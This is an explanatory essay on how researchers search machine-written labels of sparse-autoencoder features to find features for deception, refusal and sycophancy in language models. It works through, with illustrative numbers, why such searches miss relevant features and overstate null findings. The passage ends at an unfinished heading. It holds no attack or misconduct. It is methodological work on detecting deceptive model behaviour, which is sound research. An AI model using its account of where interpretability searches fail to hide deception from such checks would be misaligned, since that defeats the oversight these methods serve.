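# How searching feature labels by keyword biases findings about deception, refusal and sycophancy in language models

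## How features get text labels and how people search them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network while it runs. For language models, much of this work uses features, which are units that a second network extracts from the model's internal activity. Each feature is active on some texts and inactive on most. Public websites now host tens of millions of features, and language models have written short labels for many of them, describing what each feature seems to respond to.

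A researcher studying deception, refusal (a model turning down a request) or sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear) can type the word into a search box, choose from the features with similar labels, and start experiments within minutes. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, list this kind of search among the main ways people currently analyse features, along with reading a feature's strongest examples and browsing by hand. However, the features with matching labels may not be the ones that track the behaviour in the model. Where the two sets differ depends on how features get their labels.

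### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called its activations. Most of these numbers don't stand for a single concept. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis: models often need to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single number helps represent many of them.

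A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector x, rewrites it as a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. In the standard form the two steps are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  (the encoder)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec  (the decoder)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are vectors of constants; training sets all four. Each entry zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction dᵢ, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of whichever features are active. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. (Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest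 entries of z.)

Consider a toy model with two numbers per activation vector and a dictionary of three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, and all constants are zero. For x = (2, 0), the encoder computes (2, −1, −1) and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0). Only the first feature is active, and the decoder reconstructs x exactly. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions if only one is active at a time. If the first two occur together at strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73), the encoder gives z = (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is only half of x. Real SAEs also reconstruct their inputs imperfectly.

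Training an SAE produces a numbered list of directions, and nothing in the training objective refers to a human concept. Feature 1 of the toy dictionary might respond to cats, to the letter c, or to several things with no common name. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE as giving dimensions that each map to "a specific, human-understandable concept", which is what people hope the sparsity penalty will produce.

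Researchers can also steer the model by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Hussein and colleagues describe editing z, running the decoder, and replacing the original activation with the altered reconstruction. In the toy case, raising z₁ from 2 to 6 changes (2, 0) to (6, 0), and the model continues from there. A common shortcut is to skip the encoder and add a multiple of dᵢ directly to x.

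### Too many features to read

Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. This is a small dictionary that covers one layer of one model, but a person spending one minute on each feature would still need about 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to go through it. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* explains that each SAE currently covers a single layer, so researchers release them in sets. The set for GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, has twelve SAEs.

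Neuronpedia, created by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, is the largest public collection of this material. According to its 2024 launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, it began by crowdsourcing explanations of individual neurons and then turned to SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes it as a public database of data from inside models, with free tools that need no set-up or GPU. The site now offers search over 50 million features and other vectors, which would take one person more than 400 working years to read at a minute each.

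### How a feature gets its label

People therefore have a language model, called the explainer, do the reading. The procedure has hardly changed since OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which predates SAEs and used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called the results imperfect.

Labeling starts with running a large sample of text through the model and the SAE and recording where each feature fires. The instructions in Neuronpedia's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms, use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about three million tokens) from a public text collection, and recommend using the model's training data. The passages in which a feature fires are its activating examples. A situation that never occurs in the sample can't appear in these examples, so it is unlikely to appear in the label.

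Next, the explainer gets a prompt containing some of these examples. OpenAI's format lists each token with its activation beside it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instead marked the activating tokens inside the running text. One of its illustrations has three snippets, with marks around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". An explainer would probably describe this feature as something like "idioms". The explainer writes a phrase or sentence, and the site stores it as the feature's label.

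A feature's label depends a good deal on which examples go into the prompt. In EleutherAI's tests on GPT-2, labels written from only the examples that activated the feature most strongly were too narrow, while labels written from examples across the whole range of activation also fitted the weaker cases. Neuronpedia has mostly used the strongest examples, and its *SAE Features* states that the explainer sees the top activations.

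Features also affect the model's output, which the older prompts left out. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a prompt that adds the tokens whose probability the feature raises most and the tokens that come right after the strongest activation. The new prompt changed one feature's label from a mix of locations, political words and code to "cities". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labeled another feature "citation numbers" under the old prompt, but the token after the activation was always 8, and the new label is "say 8". Lin says the terser method may do worse on subtle patterns that stretch over longer texts, though he had not yet found an example. Deception and sycophancy seem to be such patterns, since neither is visible in a single token.

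The main argument for using language models to label features is price. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 if Llama 3.1 wrote the labels or $8,500 if Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. Anyone with a large dictionary of features therefore has a reason to use a cheap model.

Neuronpedia has used many models to write its labels. Its documentation names GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Its page for the OpenAI-style prompt, *oai_token-act-pair*, shows labels by GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In April 2025 the site added GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and two more Claude models as options for users. Recent bulk labels come from Google's small Gemini models. Lin and Chanin (2026) admit in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that many of the settings, such as the wording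 of the prompt and the data it includes, are "vibes-based". They also gave a feature's direction, without example texts, to a model trained to translate activations into English. This sometimes produced reasonable labels, and they say they have no idea why.

The choice of explainer can change what a search finds. One feature of Gemma 2B has three labels on the *oai_token-act-pair* page, all from the same prompt design. GPT-4o-mini labeled it as economic agreements or negotiations, GPT-4o as names of places, and GPT-4-turbo as specific locations or proper nouns. A researcher who searched for "negotiation" would probably find the feature under the first label but miss it under the other two.

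Some features have no label. In its documentation, Neuronpedia claims explanations only for "many features". Labels that do exist may be unusable. Neuronpedia's page for a newer prompt, *np_acts-logits-general*, lists twenty recent labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a dictionary of roughly 262,000 features in Gemma 3 27B. (The dictionary is a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input.) One label is the letter M. Another contains hundreds of words of the explainer model's working and breaks off before giving an answer. Twenty consecutive labels from one page aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that the site stores such output without a check that would catch it. Users can vote on labels and write their own, and some labels have an automatic score for how well they predict the feature's activity.

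### Three ways to search Neuronpedia, and one at Goodfire

Neuronpedia's feature search takes three forms, and only one of them uses labels to find anything.

"Search Explanations" searches the machine-written feature labels by meaning, according to the README. OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large converts the query into a vector of 256 numbers, with similar vectors for texts that have similar meanings. The site then returns the features whose labels have vectors closest to the query's. A search for "cat" also brings up "feline", "tabby" and "animal". A private copy of the site without an OpenAI key returns no results, so the tool has no plain word-matching to fall back on. The search compares the query only with the label text and does not run the language model under study.

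"Search via Inference" runs the model on a passage the user supplies and lists the features that fired most strongly. Neuronpedia demonstrates this with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. After the user selects the title's two words and searches again, the first result is a feature that activates on "Great". The user can also restrict the results to certain layers.

Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, added the third form, "TopK Search by Token", which lists the top features for each token of a passage and can hide features that fire on nearly everything. It handles only one SAE at a time, so searching all layers takes many runs. Lin used it to look for a feature that responds to words beginning with z. He entered a handful of such words and found a candidate without needing a label. He then tested the candidate on 427 z-words from a Scrabble list, and all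 of them activated it.

In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire announced Ember, a hosted service that lets programmers search feature labels and gives them access to the internals of models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* describes a search by semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning, in which the query is a "search string to compare against feature labels". The same interface can also report which features are active in a given text.

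What happens when no label fits? A search by meaning normally computes a similarity score for every label, most often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

sim(q, l) = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖),

and returns the k labels with the highest scores. Some label always has the highest score. Suppose a dictionary has no label about deception, and its nearest ones concern card tricks, insurance fraud and the word "false" in computer code. A plain top-k search for "deception" returns those three, in the same layout as a perfect match. An exact word search would have returned an empty page, and the researcher would at least know that the word was absent.

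A tool can prevent this with a minimum score. Neuronpedia's README doesn't mention one, but the live site might still use one to drop distant labels. For Goodfire, the clearest evidence is a worked example. Goodfire's *Latent Explorer* searches for "whales", requests exactly one result, and bases everything that follows on that feature. This is harmless for whales, because a large dictionary very likely covers them and the word means much the same in any context. For sycophancy, the nearest label might be about compliments or fan mail.

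### From a word to a published claim

A study that selects features by label goes through roughly the following steps, here with deception as the concept.

1. The researcher chooses a word. "Deception", "lying", "dishonesty" and "scheming" have different neighbours in the embedding space and will bring up different features. This is the first point of selection, and it comes before any contact with the model.

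2. The search ranks the labels. Features without a label drop out here, as do features whose label describes something else, such as the punctuation around a lie. Features whose label merely resembles the query come in. No choice by the researcher is involved, which makes this selection easy to overlook when writing up the method.

3. The researcher keeps some of the results, perhaps the top five or those whose activating examples look convincing. Reading the examples can throw out a bad candidate. It cannot bring back a good one that the search left out.

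4. The researcher measures or steers the features that remain. Measuring means recording their activations on, say, honest and deceptive answers; steering means raising or lowering them and comparing the outputs. Neuronpedia lets users test any feature on text of their own, so this step can be quite rigorous, and it is the first in which the model's behaviour has a say. It covers only the features that got through steps 1 to 3.

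5. The researcher draws a conclusion. In the positive case it is that these features represent deception in the model, or control it. In the negative case it is that the model or the dictionary has no such feature, or that the features for deception do nothing.

Step 5 draws a conclusion about a model or a whole dictionary, but the evidence from step 4 covers only a handful of features that passed a comparison of texts. That evidence can still support a positive claim about a particular feature, because step 4 tests that feature directly. A null finding also requires that the search found the relevant features, and nothing in steps 3 to 5 checks that it did. Even introductory material encourages people to skip this check, as when Hussein and colleagues invite readers to search their labelled map "to see if a given feature is present in Gemma Scope".

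## What a label search can show, worked out with probabilities

A label search in effect tests every feature in a dictionary for a concept. The test is positive if the search returns the feature and negative if it doesn't. The search can return features that don't track the concept and miss features that do. We can use simple probability to work out how these two errors combine and what a researcher can conclude from a search that returns many results or none. All the inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of any real dictionary.

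### How many of the results are right

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and 20 of them track deception. Each deception feature has a 0.4 probability of having a label that matches the query. For every other feature the probability is 0.003, perhaps because the feature responds to "lie" in texts about golf. On average, the search returns 0.4 × 20 = 8 deception features and 0.003 × 16,364 ≈ 49 others. Precision, the share of results that track deception, is 8/57, or about 14%. Recall, the share of deception features that the search returns, is 8/20, or 40%.

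A false-match probability of 0.003 keeps 99.7% of the irrelevant features out, which sounds like an excellent test. Most of the results are wrong anyway, because irrelevant features outnumber relevant ones by 818 to 1. Writing precision as odds makes this easier to see:

precision / (1 − precision) = [K / (N − K)] × [s / f]

N is the number of features in the dictionary, K is the number that track the concept, s is the probability that a feature that tracks the concept has a matching label, and f is the probability that any other feature has one. Here the odds that a feature with a matching label tracks the concept are 1/818 × 133 ≈ 0.16, or about one true match for every six false ones.

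Changing one input at a time gives the following.

| Change from the example | True features returned | False features returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49 | 14% | 40% |
| s rises to 0.8 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 80% |
| f falls to 0.0003 | 8 | 5 | 62% | 40% |
| f rises to 0.01 | 8 | 164 | 5% | 40% |
| Only 5 features track deception | 2 | 49 | 4% | 40% |
| 100 features track deception | 40 | 49 | 45% | 40% |
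| The dictionary has 262,144 features | 8 | 786 | 1% | 40% |

Precision depends mostly on f and on how rare the concept is. Doubling s improves precision as much as halving f, but s can't go above 1, and even s = 1 gives a precision of only 29%, while f can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Recall in this model depends only on s, so making the search stricter to reduce false matches doesn't help it find the features it misses.

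Low precision is also the easier problem to fix. *LOCATE*, an evaluation of search methods for medical reviews, uses a measure called the number needed to read, which is how many journal records someone must screen to find one relevant record. The same arithmetic applies to feature labels, and in the example the number is about seven. A researcher could read the examples behind all 57 results in an hour or so. If the researcher then keeps 90% of the true features and 10% of the false ones, precision rises from 14% to about 59%, while recall falls slightly, to 36%. Someone who skips the reading and keeps five of the 57 at random has a 46% chance of getting no true features. Real searches rank their results, and the top five may well be better than a random five, provided that closeness to the query is related to what the feature tracks.

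Nobody reads the other 16,327 features, so nobody finds the ones the search missed. The same problem arises in medicine when only patients who screen positive get the definitive examination. The screening test then seems to catch nearly every case, because the cases it missed are never found. The textbook remedy is to examine a random sample of the negatives, but that works badly here. With 12 true features among the 16,327, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 47% chance of containing none.

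### What to conclude from an empty search

Null findings rest on recall. Take the simplest case, in which a dictionary has either exactly one feature for deception or none, and a researcher thinks both equally likely beforehand. The search misses a true feature 60% of the time. Suppose also that the researcher tests every result and reliably throws out the false ones, so that the search always comes up empty if no such feature exists. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the feature exists after an empty search:

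P(exists | nothing found) = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

Here p is the prior probability and m is the miss rate. The empty search lowers the researcher's probability that the model has a deception feature from 50% to 37.5%. That is some evidence against such a feature, but far too little to claim that the model has none. A colleague who started at 90% would still be at 84%. With a miss rate of 10%, the same empty result would have lowered the first researcher's probability to 9%.

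A bird that nobody saw during a survey may still live in the wood, so ecologists use occupancy models, which estimate the chance of detecting a species together with the chance that it is present. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar panel registries, applies the same logic and corrects for panels that its detector missed. A study that finds no deception features should likewise report its search's miss rate. Without it, the reader can't tell whether the chance that such a feature exists is 37.5% or 9%.

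A search is less likely to miss every feature of a concept if the concept has many. If there were 20 features and the search had a 60% chance of missing each one independently, it would miss all 20 only about once in 27,000 tries. However, it is a strong assumption that the misses are independent.

### Why extra queries add less than they seem to

Trying more words can lower the miss rate, but how much depends on whether the queries miss independently. If "deception", "lying", "dishonesty" and three other queries each missed the feature independently with probability 0.6, all six would miss it with probability 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Six empty searches would then reduce the probability that the feature exists from 50% to about 4%.

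However, the search compares all six queries with the same label, which the explainer wrote from a handful of examples. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, the explainer relabelled a feature from ten documents that activated it and ten that didn't. If the ten activating documents happen to suggest quotation marks, the label will be about quotation marks, and searching for synonyms of lying won't find it.

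A small change to the model captures this. Suppose that half of the time the label is about something else entirely, so every query misses. The other half of the time the label is reasonable, and each query misses independently with probability 0.2. A single query still misses 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), but after six empty searches the probability that the feature exists is 33%, compared with 4% under independence. Trying more synonyms can't lower it below one third, because the queries can only rule out a feature with a reasonable label.

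A second explainer would probably help, but less than one might hope, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

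Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picks a language model at random to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of that gap must come from models correctly agreeing that certain applicants are weak, so the gap overstates how much the models share errors, and the exam results are better evidence of that. Neither study looked at feature labels. Explainers might share even more errors than models taking exams, since they usually see the same examples as well as having similar training. But three OpenAI models gave the Gemma 2B feature on Neuronpedia three different labels, so the overlap is not complete.

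The results also depend on how the researcher combines the labels. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Exam-takers can't take advantage of this because they don't know which model to believe. A researcher searching labels can to some extent, by collecting every feature with at least one matching label and removing the mistakes with a later test. But this also brings in more false matches. With five explainers whose false matches were independent, the 49 false features in the example would become about 244.

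### Estimating what both methods missed

Estimating the miss rate requires evidence other than the labels. One option is to search the same dictionary a second way, such as by selecting features according to how they respond to honest and deceptive texts. The overlap between the two sets then gives an estimate of how many features both methods missed. Fisheries scientists devised this method, called capture-recapture, in the 1890s to count fish. They caught some fish, marked and released them, and then checked how many fish in the next catch were marked.

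Suppose label search yields 12 confirmed features and activation-based selection yields 15, with 6 in both sets. Label search found 6 of the 15 features that the other method turned up, which suggests a recall of 40%. If its 12 features are 40% of the total, the total is 30. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give the general formulas for two searchers A and B:

total ≈ (A × B) / both = (12 × 15) / 6 = 30

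missed by both ≈ (A − both)(B − both) / both = (6 × 9) / 6 = 9

The two methods have found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different features between them, and 9 remain unseen.

With counts this small, the estimate is very rough. Chapman's correction for small samples, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies to two disease registers, gives a total of 28.7 with a 95% interval of about 18 to 39. The lower end is impossible because 21 features have already been found. Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's formula tends to underestimate. Their own formula, for searches that stop after a preset number of finds, gives an average of 17.5 missed features with a standard deviation of 15. The example data are therefore compatible with a handful of unseen features or with several dozen, and a paper that reported "9 missed" without a range would overstate the accuracy of its estimate.

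The method has done well where the counts are larger. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tested it on deaths at work in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. Four registers combined contained exactly 246 deaths. Another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265. These results are reassuring, although 246 is a minimum, because it leaves out any death missing from all four registers.

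The formula mainly assumes that every item is equally easy to find, and that finding an item by one method doesn't make the other method more likely to find it. These assumptions are doubtful for features. A feature that responds strongly and consistently to texts about lying will probably get a clear label and also stand out when a researcher compares honest with deceptive texts. Both methods then find the same easy features. The large overlap makes the methods look more thorough than they are, and the estimate comes out too low.

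Suppose there are 70 features for deception, 10 easy to find and 60 hard. Label search finds each easy feature with probability 0.6, and activation-based selection finds each with probability 0.9. Each method finds each hard feature with probability 0.1. On average, label search finds 6 + 6 = 12 features, activation-based selection finds 9 + 6 = 15, and the overlap is 5.4 + 0.6 = 6. These are the same three counts as before, so the formula again estimates 30 features in total and 9 unseen, when there are actually 70 in total and 49 unseen.

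*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns of the same problem in hospital records, where the doctor who codes a diagnosis often also reports the case to the other register. It recommends using at least three sources, because you can't tell from two sources alone whether they depend on each other. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be small if label search mainly finds features for words about deception and activation-based selection mainly finds features that are active while the model deceives. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero, and the sensible conclusion is that the two methods may be searching for different things.

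### Testing fifty features at once

Suppose the researcher takes 50 retrieved features and tests whether each is more active on deceptive answers than on honest ones. A feature counts as a hit if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the feature made no distinction. If none of the 50 makes any distinction and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

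1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

with 2.5 false hits expected. Even if 7 of the 50 are genuine, as a precision of 14% would suggest, the other 43 produce at least one false hit with probability 89%.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which can't have learned anything. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of the model's internal measurements correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

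The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false hit by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/50 = 0.001. The chance of at least one false hit is then at most the sum of the individual chances, 50 × 0.001 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. An effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level is detected only 31% of the time at the stricter threshold.

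Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits the expected share of false hits among all hits, which allows a few mistakes in a long list. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × 0.05/50, so the thresholds are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The last p-value under its threshold counts as a hit, and so do all the smaller ones. If the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0045 and 0.0049, and the rest are above 0.05, all five are hits because the fifth is under 0.005. This includes the fourth, even though it is over its own threshold of 0.004. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

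Label search has one advantage in this arithmetic, which is that it tests fewer features and so can use a less strict significance threshold. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, points out that in a dictionary of 32,000 features, many will seem to go with any given concept by chance alone, and controls for this with artificial comparison features called knockoffs. Testing all 16,384 features in the running example would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.000003. An effect that a single test detects 80% of the time would then be detected only 3% of the time. Label search would find about 2 of its 7 true features, while testing everything would find fewer than 1 of 20. The advantage disappears with about six times as many test prompts, because testing everything then finds nearly all 20, and label search still can't find more than 7.

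### Why a correction does not repair the selection

Geneticists make the same choice when they drop most genes before testing the rest. van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, note that such a filter always removes some genes with real effects, which no later test can recover. In the running example, 12 of the 20 deception features are never tested. The Bonferroni correction limits false claims only about the features it covers.

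A filter can also invalidate the correction for multiple tests. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, which introduced a widely used gene-analysis program, requires that any filter applied before testing be independent of the test result for genes with no real effect. Choosing features by label usually meets this condition, because the explainer wrote the labels from general text long before the researcher collected any honest and deceptive answers. The problem arises if the researcher then uses those answers to narrow the list. Suppose that none of the 50 features tracks deception, and the researcher drops the 40 with the smallest differences between honest and deceptive answers, then applies Bonferroni to the remaining 10. Each p-value must now be below 0.005, but the remaining 10 are the most extreme of 50, so the real chance of a false hit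 is about 22% instead of 5%. In simulations by van Iterson and colleagues, a filter that used the difference between the two groups raised the false discovery rate above its 5% target, and the rate rose further as the filter removed more genes. Filters that ignored the groups did not have this effect.

Picking the best result causes a related error. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated an analyst who reports a 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate scores highest, when one candidate has a true value of 4 and the rest have 0. With Bonferroni intervals, the reported interval contained the chosen candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had scored highest. Ordinary intervals never contained the true value in those cases. An analyst who picks the wrong feature is therefore also likely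 to overrate it. Measuring the chosen feature again on new prompts avoids this. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, choose features on 7,063 prompts, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for each task, and measure effects on 1,755 others.

Even a properly corrected test on fresh data can measure the wrong thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes errors that standard statistics can fix, such as a missing correction, from a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. If the deceptive answers in a test contain words like "secret" and "pretend" more often than the honest ones, a feature for those words will pass any threshold. Label search makes this more likely because it selects features whose examples were about the query word.

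### The statistical meaning of selection bias

Statisticians use "selection bias" in more than one sense, and two of them apply here. A common definition in epidemiology, cited in *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research*, is the error that arises when the people in a study don't represent the population that the study is about. In the literature on testing, *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) uses the term for the loss of error guarantees when researchers explore their data before deciding what to test. Narrowing 50 features to 10 and choosing a winner are examples of the testing sense. Label search itself fits the epidemiologists' definition, where the population is all the features that track deception and the sample is the features the search retrieves.

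*Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) builds on a division of this bias into internal and external parts. Internal bias is error in the answer about the sample itself. External bias is the difference between the correct answer for the sample and the correct answer for the population. Suppose raising one of the 8 retrieved deception features makes the model lie 2 percentage points more often on average, and raising one of the 12 missed features makes it lie 10 points more often. A careful steering experiment on the retrieved features will give 2, which is correct for them, but the average for all 20 is 6.8. Anyone who concludes from the experiment that deception features barely matter is relying on an estimate with an external bias of 4.8 points, which more prompts or stricter thresholds won't reduce.

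Steering can keep internal bias low because the labels existed before the experiment and the intervention can't change which features the search returned. The bias returns if the researcher steers 50 features, keeps the three that changed the output most, and reports their average effect from the same runs.

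## How often feature labels are wrong, and in which direction

The example in the last section assumed that 40% of deception features and 0.3% of other features have a matching label. Measuring these two numbers would require a complete list of the features that track deception, which nobody has. Researchers have instead measured how well labels fit features in general. In two studies, about half of the labels were good. Many of the bad labels belong to features with no clear pattern. When a feature does have a clear pattern, its label tends to be too broad.

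### How automatic scores grade a label

A large dictionary has too many labels for people to check, so a second language model, the scorer, usually grades them. Four grading methods are common.

| Method | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The scorer reads the label and predicts how active the feature is on each token of a passage | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | The scorer reads the label and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | Accuracy |
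| Fuzzing | The scorer reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | Accuracy |
| Embedding | An embedding model turns the label and the passages into vectors | How reliably activating passages lie closer to the label than other passages do |

For detection and fuzzing, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, uses balanced accuracy:

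BA = ½ × (share of activating items accepted + share of other items rejected)

Guessing therefore gives 0.5, however many items of each type the test contains.

The four methods often disagree because each tests a different part of the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares them on the same features. Fuzzing scores correlate fairly well with detection (0.73) and simulation (0.75), but detection and simulation correlate at only 0.44, and simulation and embedding at 0.28. One label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer classified the marked words as fitting the label, but classified the feature as inactive when the passages had no marks. Another label scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned motion, which helped the embedding model match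 them to the label but was almost no help in predicting the feature's activation on individual tokens. A "deception" label could likewise score well on embedding even if the feature responds only to a particular word in stories about fraud.

A good score doesn't require a good label. Chen examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. The site had cut the activating passages around the feature's strongest token, so the peak was in the middle of 91.3% of them. Chen tried ignoring the label and answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

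This comparison depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct from Neuronpedia's code, because the site doesn't store which tokens were marked. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random, the rule that ignores the label would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the scorers. The scorers also don't seem to have used this rule, since they rarely gave its answer on the few items where it was wrong (16 per scorer). Labels do contain real information. When Chen cut ordinary text at random points, one commercial model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations of 49 features, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can match or beat it.

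### Why labels with high scores are often too broad

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 describes a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly for this unit, even though the unit does not fire on most uses of the word.

Suppose a detection test has 50 passages in which the unit fires and 50 random passages in which it doesn't, and one random passage in 500 contains "stop". A scorer given the label "stop" accepts all of the first 50 and rejects 99.8% of the others, so balanced accuracy (BA) is ½ × (1 + 0.998) = 0.999. If the test instead compares against 50 passages that contain "stop" in phrases where the unit doesn't fire, such as "bus stop", the scorer accepts those too, and BA is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Changing only the comparison passages lowers the same label's score from nearly perfect to chance.

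This problem is called recall bias. The label covers every case in which the feature fires (high recall) but also many in which it doesn't (low precision). Precision and recall here describe how well one label fits one feature, whereas in the last section they described how well search results fit a concept.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests how well different scores detect wrong labels, using units in image classifiers. One test made the described concept broader and counted how often the score fell. For two layers of one classifier, recall never fell. The correlation between description and activation fell in 99% to 100% of cases when it was calculated over all the images, but in only about half when it was calculated over the most strongly activating images plus a random sample. OpenAI calculated its simulation scores for GPT-2 the second way, using text instead of images.

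A better test would use comparison passages that are hard to tell apart from the activating ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 50 passages per feature in which the feature does not activate but another feature with a similar direction does. With such passages, "stop" should no longer score highly.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to measure how common overly broad labels are. They trained SAEs on models that detect AI-written text. For some features, they asked language models to turn each label into a regular expression, a search pattern such as "any number followed by a full stop". They then compared the pattern's matches with the feature's real activations. They scored the agreement with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only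 if both are high. About half of the labels scored above 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Dugan and colleagues describe this check as informal and don't give the number of features. The check also suits features that respond to particular words or punctuation, which were the most predictive in their detectors. No regular expression can match sycophancy, so the result is weak evidence about labels for behaviours. Dugan and colleagues add that a test can miss an overly broad label. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the test texts contain no other Toms, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score.

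A broad label can cause a false positive or a false negative in a label search, depending on the query. Suppose a feature responds only to insurance fraud but is labeled "deception". A search for "deception" returns it, even though it doesn't respond to most kinds of deception. If it were labeled "financial topics", a search for "fraud" would probably miss it.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the second type. A feature of Gemma 2 9B responds to Dart, a programming language, but Neuronpedia's label describes coding syntax and web development. A text about HTML, written to fit that label, didn't activate the feature, while a text about Dart activated it at 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. A search for "Dart" would probably have missed this feature, even though its label is roughly on topic.

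### How many labels hold up

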